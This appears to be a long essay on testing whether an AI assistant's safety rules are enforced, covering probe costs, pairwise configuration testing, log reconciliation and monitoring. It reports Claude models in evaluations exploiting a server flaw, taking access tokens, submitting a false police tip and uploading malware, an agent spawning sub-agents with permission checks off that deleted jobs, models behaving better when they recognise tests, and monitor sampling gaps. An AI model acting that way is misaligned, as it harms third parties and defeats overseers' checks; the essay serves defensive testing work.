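An agent costs more to test because the software calls the model again after every tool result and resends the whole conversation each time. Suppose a task takes ten calls. The first sends 3,000 tokens. Before each later call, the conversation grows by another 3,000, of which 500 come from the model and 2,500 from a tool (about the length of an average web page, according to Anthropic's documentation). The ten calls send 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 165,000 tokens and produce 5,000, which costs $0.76 per probe, or $283 a night.

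Caching reduces the cost of a probe. The provider charges $5 per million tokens to store the earlier part of the conversation and $0.20 per million to reuse it. With caching, the agent stores 30,000 tokens and reuses 135,000 per probe, and the total cost is about $0.28.

| 373 probes on one configuration | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat reply | $4.48 | $8.95 |
| Ten-call agent task, without caching | $283 | $567 |
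| Ten-call agent task, with caching | $103 | $197 |

Pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one doubles these figures, and long documents also raise them. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the model fetches one web page and uses 25,039 input tokens and 931 output tokens. At Opus 5.5's prices, that costs about ten times as much as the chat probe.

Difficult tasks can cost far more than these estimates. Franzen gives average costs for FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether an agent's code is good enough to merge into a real project. Fable 5.2 cost $6.72 per task at its high effort setting, while Opus 5.5 at maximum effort cost $12.82 for nearly the same score, despite its lower price per token. At those settings, running 373 such tasks would cost about $2,500 with Fable and $4,800 with Opus. Fable at maximum effort averaged $44.70 per task, or about $16,700 for 373 tasks.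 A refund takes much less work than a programming task, and a tester can often stop a probe as soon as the outcome is clear. But a company that tests the safety rules of a programming agent every night could face bills of this size.

The shop can't use Anthropic's discount for batched requests on its live probes, because a batch wouldn't pass through the shop's chat window. Anthropic also charges 10% more to keep processing in the United States. If the shop pays this for real customers, it should pay it for its probes too.

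### Payments, upkeep and false alarms

A refund test needs an order to refund. If every probe required a real $250 purchase and the payment provider kept a 3% fee, fees would total about $2,800 a night, more than 600 times the cost of running the model for chat probes. The shop could instead create orders marked as paid without a real payment. The provider might then reject the permitted refunds because it had never received any money, and the tests would be inconclusive.

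Creating a separate test customer for each order, at 373 probes a night, produces about 136,000 fake customers a year. Someone has to keep them out of mailing lists and sales reports. Reusing customers saves this work, but an old approval or refund might then affect a later test.

Stand-ins for tools need upkeep because the real tools change. No published figure seems to exist for the upkeep of enforcement tests, but Anthropic's experience with training environments gives some idea of the problem. Like tests, these environments combine tasks with automatic scoring. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems that included broken tasks, misconfiguration and ways to cheat. The company had been creating environments faster than it could check them.

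Investigating alarms takes time even when nothing is wrong. A filter that normally catches 95% of test messages would miss about 19 of 373. Spending five minutes on each miss would take an engineer more than an hour and a half every day. At an assumed $100 an hour, a two-hour investigation costs as much as 45 nights of chat probes. Hurrying through alarms can also do harm. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use for longer.

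Finding out months later what a test did can cost even more. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for break-ins by its models during hacking tests. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. If the flagged transcripts averaged 10,000 tokens each, reading them would cost about $370,000 at Opus 5.5's list price. The larger search found no further incidents as serious as the four.

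### Tests that acted on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways their testers and users had not intended. Federal, state and local government agencies ran some of these sites. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an evaluation in which Claude Mythos Preview received an error from a university's public analysis tool, found a security flaw in another script on the server and used it to run the calculations there. In another evaluation, Mythos 5 took access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map to reach data that the government charged for. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026) adds that Mythos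 5 accepted a website's data-use terms through one of the site's own applications.

Two precautions that the shop might also use failed in other cases. An unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident, and the model submitted the real form instead. In a separate evaluation, testers told Claude Haiku 4.5 to stop before the final submission, but it submitted forms several times because it expected another confirmation page. A practice copy is therefore safe only if the agent can't reach the real form, and an instruction to stop doesn't make a real form safe to test.

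In the best-known case, on 18 July, Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, run by the Philadelphia police, had a form asking for information about an unsolved murder. Haiku submitted the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect.

According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms. A list of permitted actions would have been safer than a list of forbidden ones, because leaving an action off a list of permitted ones usually blocks something harmless. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the same reason for refusing by default.

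The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the police found it in their records after Anthropic contacted them. By the department's account, Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the test, and notified the department nine days later, on 7 October. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) adds that Anthropic ended the automated test and introduced an extra validation step for future ones.

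Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact. That is probably right, but in Philadelphia the recipient's spam filter limited the harm, not any safeguard in the test. Other tests have done more damage. One hacking test was left connected to the internet because of what Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes as a misunderstanding with a testing partner, and a Claude model uploaded malware. The malware ran on 15 systems before it was removed, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

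In response to the October cases, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behavior. It had already suspended access for some high-risk evaluations. When Anthropic tested its new blocking measures, they stopped every reported case, but the company already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that the measures would stop new ones.

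### When an enforcement probe does harm

The October cases can't show how often enforcement probes cause harm, because Anthropic's evaluations differ from the shop's probes. The evaluations mostly examined what a model could do or how it behaved, often with open-ended tasks on other people's websites, while the shop checks one known rule on its own system. The models in the July hacking tests also ran without Anthropic's usual safeguards, which must be on during an enforcement probe.

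An enforcement probe attempts a forbidden action, so the action happens if enforcement fails. If the refund rule is missing, the shop loses the money. If a rule against emailing customer lists to strangers fails, a stranger receives the list. Testers should therefore choose a forbidden action that would harm nobody except themselves. For example, the shop can send an invented customer list to a mailbox it owns. Reuters' reporters took a similar precaution with Grok by using photographs of themselves and one another.

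Some of Anthropic's August 2026 rules for organizations that run hacking tests would also help here. Every prompt should state the permitted targets and actions, and a monitor given these limits should end any run that breaks them. Testers should confirm beforehand that the task is possible, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for another way to finish it. Many of the October cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Before its nightly run, the shop should at least check that its test orders exist and its tool stand-ins respond.

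Careless probes can expose real people's data. Suppose the shop has a rule that the assistant must not reveal one customer's order to another. If an engineer tests the rule by asking about a real customer's order and the rule fails, the engineer sees that customer's address, and a copy may remain in the test records. The engineer can avoid this by inventing two customers, placing an order as one, and asking about it as the other.

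The refund probes would also create work for the shop's staff. Each successful test of the rule leaves a pending request in the approval queue, so 373 probes would leave 373 requests for somebody to reject. Real customers would wait behind them. Staff who know that most requests are tests might also stop reading them carefully, which would weaken the rule the probes are meant to check. The shop should withdraw each test request automatically once the checker has seen it.

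Probes can also distort statistics. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, about 95% of the transcripts flagged as high risk came from its own teams and red-teamers, so the total would have greatly overstated malicious use. The shop's count of blocked refunds would also be misleading if it included hundreds of probes a night.

Repeated forbidden requests can also get an account banned. If the shop's own software bans the test customer, later probes will fail because of the ban rather than the safeguards being tested. If the model's provider bans the shop, the assistant could stop working for every customer. Dummy card numbers are unlikely to get the shop banned, but requests for help with weapons might. A separate provider account for tests would protect the live service, though it might not have the same filter settings.

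### Permission for outside testers

An operator can authorize tests of its own system, but a journalist or academic who tries to get around a safeguard may break the provider's terms of service. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people under that law for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't prevent private lawsuits, and because it concerns security flaws, it may not cover testing whether a chatbot will write something its operator forbids.

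*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to make two commitments. A legal safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from legal action by the company, provided the researchers follow established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbor would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue doesn't help someone who has lost access halfway through a study. Malicious users can also claim to be doing research, so the paper suggests letting independent bodies such as universities vet researchers, or giving suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

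Companies already accept some outside reports. Anthropic has a responsible disclosure policy with a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities, and its private bug bounty programs pay people for finding flaws, including flaws in its models. Before starting, an outside tester should check whether such a policy covers a missing content filter and permits the planned tests.

Neither kind of safe harbor could give permission on behalf of a third party. If a tester's agent breaks into another company's website, a promise from the AI provider doesn't bind that company. Companies that run tests can be sued too. The Pulse of NH reports that a nonprofit sued OpenAI after an OpenAI agent allegedly accessed the computers of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without authorization during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI says the suit is completely without merit.

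### Safer tests are less like production

Most ways of making a live test safer replace part of the production stack or change how the stack treats the test, so they can hide the faults the test is supposed to find.

| Safer method | Harm it reduces | Fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test tenant: a separate area of the live service with invented customers | Exposure of real data | A wrong setting that affects only real customers |
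| Dry-run tool: a tool that records an action without taking it | Unwanted payments, emails and forms | A payment service that mishandles a real request |
| Staging copy | Harm to customers when engineers break a filter on purpose | One live server with old settings |
| Copied traffic: duplicates of real requests, sent to a test system | Changes to the replies that customers receive | A fault in the live system that the test system doesn't share |

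Copied traffic is useful because it contains requests that no engineer would have invented, but it also puts real customers' card numbers in a second system. If that system has working tools, a customer could receive the same refund twice, so copied traffic usually needs dry-run tools. Copied traffic also works poorly for long conversations, because the customer's next message responds to what the live assistant wrote, and the test assistant may have written something else.

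Several of these methods need a flag that marks a request as a test, and the flag can change enforcement, as Anthropic's internal-use flag did on its contractor platforms. The effect of a flag depends on where engineers put it. Here are two ways for the shop to avoid paying out money during tests:

```python
# Version 1: the flag skips the refund rule
def handle_refund(call, is_test):
    if is_test:
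        return "dry run: nothing paid"
    return run_refund(call, approvals, payments)

# Version 2: the flag changes only where the payment goes
def handle_refund(call, is_test):
    destination = fake_payments if is_test else payments
    return run_refund(call, approvals, destination)
```

In the first version, a forbidden test refund never leaves the account, even if somebody has deleted the rule. The second version applies the rule before it uses the flag, so if the rule is missing, a payment appears in the fake records. The checker should still watch the real account, because cancelling an order might trigger a payment to the customer through other code that ignores the flag.

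It is safer to leave the flag out of the request. The shop can instead keep a list of test customers that only the checker and the accounts department can read. The live system then cannot easily treat the probes differently. The accountants can still remove the probes from the statistics afterwards, but every payment in these tests is real.

Special access for outside testers involves the same trade-off. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. According to Anthropic, both companies relaxed some of the safety filters around their models because they would have interfered with the tests. This made sense for studying the models' own behavior, but it removed some of the parts an enforcement test would check. OpenAI also tested Claude through Anthropic's API instead of the Claude app, so its tests couldn't show how the app enforced its rules.

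Anthropic's suspension of internet access creates a similar gap. The company has dropped some public evaluations and taken others offline, but Search Engine Journal notes that the company's report announces no change to web access in customer products. So Claude can still use the live web for customers, but not in Anthropic's internal evaluations. The suspension seems justified given what happened in Philadelphia, but while it lasts, Anthropic will learn less from those evaluations about how Claude behaves on real websites.

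To limit the problem, the shop could run most of the 373 probes through the fake payment service, with the flag placed after the rule, and use real orders with no flag for one pair on each of its three surfaces. Those six $250 purchases would cost about $45 a night in fees, at the assumed 3%.

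## What can end-to-end tests not establish?

Suppose the shop has grown and now offers its assistant on four surfaces (the website, the phone app, the support staff's tool and a messaging service), in three regions, with five models, and with streaming on or off. Money can go back to a customer by three tool routes (the refund tool, a cancelled order or a second agent), and there are two types of customer account. These settings make 4 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 configurations, and sending 373 probes to each takes 268,560 requests. If every model cost as much as Opus 5.5, a night of chat probes would cost about $3,200, and a night of ten-call agent tasks would cost about $74,000 even with caching.

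Most of this expense comes from looking for rare faults in every configuration. If a filter is missing from a configuration, one forbidden request and one permitted request should reveal it. Covering all 720 configurations this way takes 1,440 requests, or about $17 in model fees for the card rule. The shop could afford to run these tests every night, but they would probably miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests in just one configuration.

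### Covering every pair of settings

Pairwise testing reduces the number of configurations. Instead of trying every combination, the engineers choose a set in which every two settings from different categories appear together at least once. The shop has 147 such pairs, and each configuration contains 15 of them. The set must have at least 20 configurations, because five models and four surfaces make 20 pairs by themselves, and each configuration can contain only one of those. For the shop, 20 are also enough:

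```python
plan = [
    dict(model=m, surface=s,
         region=(m + s) % 3,
         tool_route=(m + 2 * s) % 3,
         streaming=(m + s) % 2,
         account=(m + s // 2) % 2)
    for m in range(5) for s in range(4)
]
```

This plan includes at least one configuration with any fault that depends on one or two settings, such as a filter that is missing from the phone app when streaming is on. It could miss a fault that also requires a particular model. The shop's settings form 593 triples, and 20 configurations contain at most 400 of them. Covering larger combinations soon becomes expensive:

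| Combinations covered | Configurations needed | Requests at 373 each |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of settings | 20 | 7,460 |
| Every three | At least 60 | At least 22,380 |
| Every four | At least 180 | At least 67,140 |
| Every five | At least 360 | At least 134,280 |
| All six | 720 | 268,560 |

### How many settings does a fault involve?

Between 1999 and 2004, the US standards agency, NIST, studied how many factors combine to cause a software failure. According to its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most of the failures it examined, progressively fewer involved three or more, and all or nearly all involved at most six. A factor can be an input or a setting. In NIST's example of a two-factor fault, the software fails only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2.

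The share of faults that pairwise testing would find varies widely. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* says that two interacting variables trigger 70% to 95% of failures. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites studies in which pairwise testing could have identified between 50% and 97% of faults. It also describes a fault, found by NIST in 15 years of medical device recalls, that depended on four factors, including a dose the patient had requested and exactly 31 elapsed days.

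NIST calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but says they can't guarantee finding every defect. For software with hundreds of settings, testing these combinations takes far fewer tests than trying every configuration. The shop has only six settings, so testing every six-way combination would mean testing all 720 configurations.

An archived NIST page, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, describes the evidence as "certainly not conclusive". One reason is that researchers can count only the failures that somebody noticed and diagnosed. A fault that needs eight unusual conditions at once might stay undiscovered, so the observed maximum of six may be too low. Rick Kuhn, one of the NIST researchers, says in LogiGear Magazine's *D. Richard Kuhn* that the choice of test values is critical unless a variable has only a few possible values.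 A customer's message can have thousands of possible lengths. If the shop's authorization service received only the first 1,024 bytes, a test plan that covered every pair of settings but used only short messages would miss the fault.

It is unclear whether the same pattern holds for AI systems. *TestifAI* (2026), which is about testing image and other deep learning models, describes its method as assuming that most failures involve few factors. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes combinatorial tests of a model's neurons, output labels and internal representation of images, not of deployment settings. There seems to be no published count of how many deployment settings interact in enforcement failures.

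The incidents described earlier fit NIST's pattern loosely. Anthropic's missing classifiers depended on one setting, the surface, and Microsoft's Copilot fault depended on the mail folder. Anthropic's compiler bug depended on at least three settings: the chip, the model configuration and the batch size, the last of which a tester can't choose.

Whether a test suite covers "every pair" depends on how the engineers divide the settings. *M³-Test* (2026), which applies combinatorial testing to models that answer questions about images, makes this point about its own factors. If the shop treated surface and region as one setting with 12 options, it would need at least 60 configurations instead of 20, but it would also cover every triple of surface, region and model. *M³-Test* therefore judges a small test suite by comparing the failures it exposes with those a complete suite exposes. The shop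 could do the same once by running all 1,440 paired requests and checking how many of the failures the 20 configurations would have found.

### Surfaces that nobody listed

End-to-end tests can't establish that enforcement works on a surface the engineers have forgotten, as Anthropic had forgotten its human-feedback platforms. An automatic inventory helps find such surfaces. Each night, a program could list the credentials that called the model server or can move money, and report any that are missing from the test plan.

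An inventory of credentials misses any surface that shares a credential with another, that nobody used on the day it covers, or whose developers opened their own account with a model provider. Routes that are found may still go untested. The *guardscope* workload did not exercise 11 of its 15 routes.

Agents can also create new routes while they run. ai.rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 report in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with permission checks switched off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic wasn't logging that employee's AI use and discovered these agents only because of the deletion. A nightly inventory might also have missed them if they had started and finished within the day.

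### Comparing requests with filter verdicts

Log reconciliation uses real traffic instead of probes. Suppose the model server gives every reply an ID, and the output filter copies the ID into its log with each verdict. Any ID that appears in the server's log but not in the filter's belongs to an unfiltered reply. Here is an invented day at the shop:

| Caller | Replies from the model server | Verdicts in the filter's log | Replies without a verdict |
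|---|---|---|---|
| Website | 120,000 | 121,200 | 0 |
| Phone app | 50,000 | 49,600 | 400 |
| Messaging service | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Staff tool | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |
| Unlisted credential | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Total | 199,800 | 199,800 | 1,200 |

The filter checked 1,200 of the website's replies twice, after timeouts, and never checked another 1,200, so the totals match exactly. An engineer who compared only the totals would conclude that the filter had checked everything. Matching the IDs reveals both the duplicates and the unchecked replies. The phone app's 400 unfiltered replies are 0.8% of its traffic, and if they all came from one server, the engineers know to inspect that server. The unlisted credential belongs to a surface that was missing from the inventory.

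The shop can reconcile payments the same way, by checking that every payment of more than $200 to a customer has an approval for that order and amount. This would reveal money paid out through a cancelled order, whichever tool caused the payment.

Reconciliation is probably the best complement to end-to-end tests for finding partial faults, because it covers every logged request and costs almost nothing in model fees. But the shop still needs probes, because a verdict in the log doesn't show that the system acted on it. The two lists would match perfectly even if the filter were in logging mode or received only part of each reply. Reconciliation also can't find a model server that keeps no log. And if the gateway, rather than the model server, assigned the IDs, requests that bypassed the gateway would be missing from both lists.

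### A filter can run and still be weak

The dummy card number, like the EICAR file, shows only that a filter is running. An attacker might ask for the digits as words, in reverse, or one per message. The engineers could add probes for all three, but attackers would try something else.

For difficult content, such as help with weapons, the quality of a filter is a separate research problem. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage design. A detector that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which evaluates both sides of the conversation. Fewer attacks succeeded against this design than against any other approach Anthropic had tested, and nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on almost any forbidden request.

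The design also affects how an operator should test whether the filter is running. An innocent message reaches only the first stage, so the test result would be the same even if the second stage were disconnected. The tester needs a message that is certain to reach the second stage, and a reconciliation needs to account for most exchanges never reaching that stage.

Adversarial testing, in which skilled people or programs try to defeat a filter, provides better evidence of the filter's quality than a fixed set of probes does. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a system that government testers built to improve attacks automatically. The system developed a weaker jailbreak into a universal one, which Anthropic used to improve its safeguards. A fixed set of probes would be very unlikely to include an attack like this.

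Tests also need to cover whole conversations. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how models behave in real use. A model may respond properly at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because it may only reflect the attackers' lack of skill. thezvi infers from Anthropic's August report that the UK's AI Security Institute is much better at finding new jailbreaks than the company's other methods are. If so, a clean result from those other methods would have been falsely reassuring. Adversarial testers also usually attack one version of a system through one interface, so they could approve a filter that is missing from the phone app. thezvi suspects that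 someone who gets past Anthropic's classifiers may well have gone around them instead of defeating them.

### Watching real traffic

Monitoring real conversations can find attacks that no tester has invented. Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude assess many of its own conversations for potential harm just after replying. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on Fable 5, these assessments catch 78% of the conversations flagged by a more expensive classifier, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The system flags conversations for investigation but doesn't block them.

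The 78% may overstate the share of harmful conversations the system finds, because it leaves out those that both methods miss. Even a 1% false-positive rate can create a lot of work for investigators. If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and the system flags 78% of those and 1% of the harmless ones, investigators have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find 78 real cases.

Many companies would therefore check only a sample, which can reveal widespread misuse but is a poor way to find a rare enforcement failure. ai.rud.is lists the rates at which Anthropic's offline monitors sampled its internal traffic. They checked all of some agents' output, 25% of important tool calls by common coding agents, 0.2% of other tool-related traffic, and 0.02% of the rest. The hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate,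 a single bad request has a 1-in-500 chance of review, and it takes about 1,500 bad requests to reach a 95% chance that a monitor examines at least one.

Monitors that read an agent's written reasoning may also become less useful. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of unreleased models, described in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A monitor that compares payments with approvals doesn't depend on those properties.

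### Changes between runs and faults under load

If an engineer switches off a filter at 10:05 and restores it at 10:50, probes sent on the hour will miss the outage. A configuration audit can detect the change by recording every setting on every server whenever it changes and comparing it with an approved list. But an audit won't detect that a provider has updated the model behind a filter, that a server has the right file but hasn't loaded it, or that an approved setting is wrong.

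Failures under heavy load are harder to test for safely. Suppose the shop's filter can check 60 replies a second. At night, the filter keeps up with traffic and every probe passes. During a sale, the model servers produce 90 replies a second, and if the filter lets through whatever it can't check in time, a third of the replies reach customers unchecked. Sending enough probes to cause this overload would slow the service for real customers.

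The engineers can run a load test on staging instead, if staging has the same balance of capacity. A configuration audit that compared the two capacities might catch the problem earlier. If both miss it, reconciling the logs hour by hour will show the missing verdicts after the first busy day. Some load faults depend on exact timing and may not appear in any of these checks. Kuhn and Kacker's *Combinatorial Testing* lists timing among the complications for its claim that covering small combinations gives strong assurance.

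When a probe fails, engineers can look for the fault by tracing the request, if every component logs the same request ID. If the tool runtime recorded a refund call and the approval queue recorded nothing, they should start with the connection between the two. But a component that received the request and failed to log it looks the same in the logs as one that never received it, so they may have to repeat the probe with more detailed logging.

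### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a probe may behave better than it would with a real customer. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of such awareness shaping a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5, but points out that the company doesn't give the size or direction of the effect. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi). In one test, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) calls this result tentative.

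This matters most for rules that only the model enforces. If the shop only instructed its assistant to hold large refunds, a model that recognised the probes might hold them in every test but still issue them to real customers. Running more probes of the same kind would make the result look more certain but no more accurate.

It matters much less for `run_refund`, which does the same thing whatever the model believes about the customer. A suspicious model could fail to request the refund, but then the paired test returns "no verdict" instead of a pass. A filter built on a language model falls in between, since it might also judge an obvious test message differently from a real one.

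The engineers can make recognition less likely by giving test customers ordinary names, varied orders and realistic complaints. They can also compare probes with real traffic. Suppose the assistant requests the refund in 50% of 373 probes, but in 80% of real complaints about broken goods worth more than $200. The margin of error on the first figure is about five percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. The model may have recognised the probes, or real customers may describe their problems more clearly. If the two rates match, that is some reassurance about how often the assistant requests refunds, but the model could still treat probes differently in ways the engineers haven't measured.
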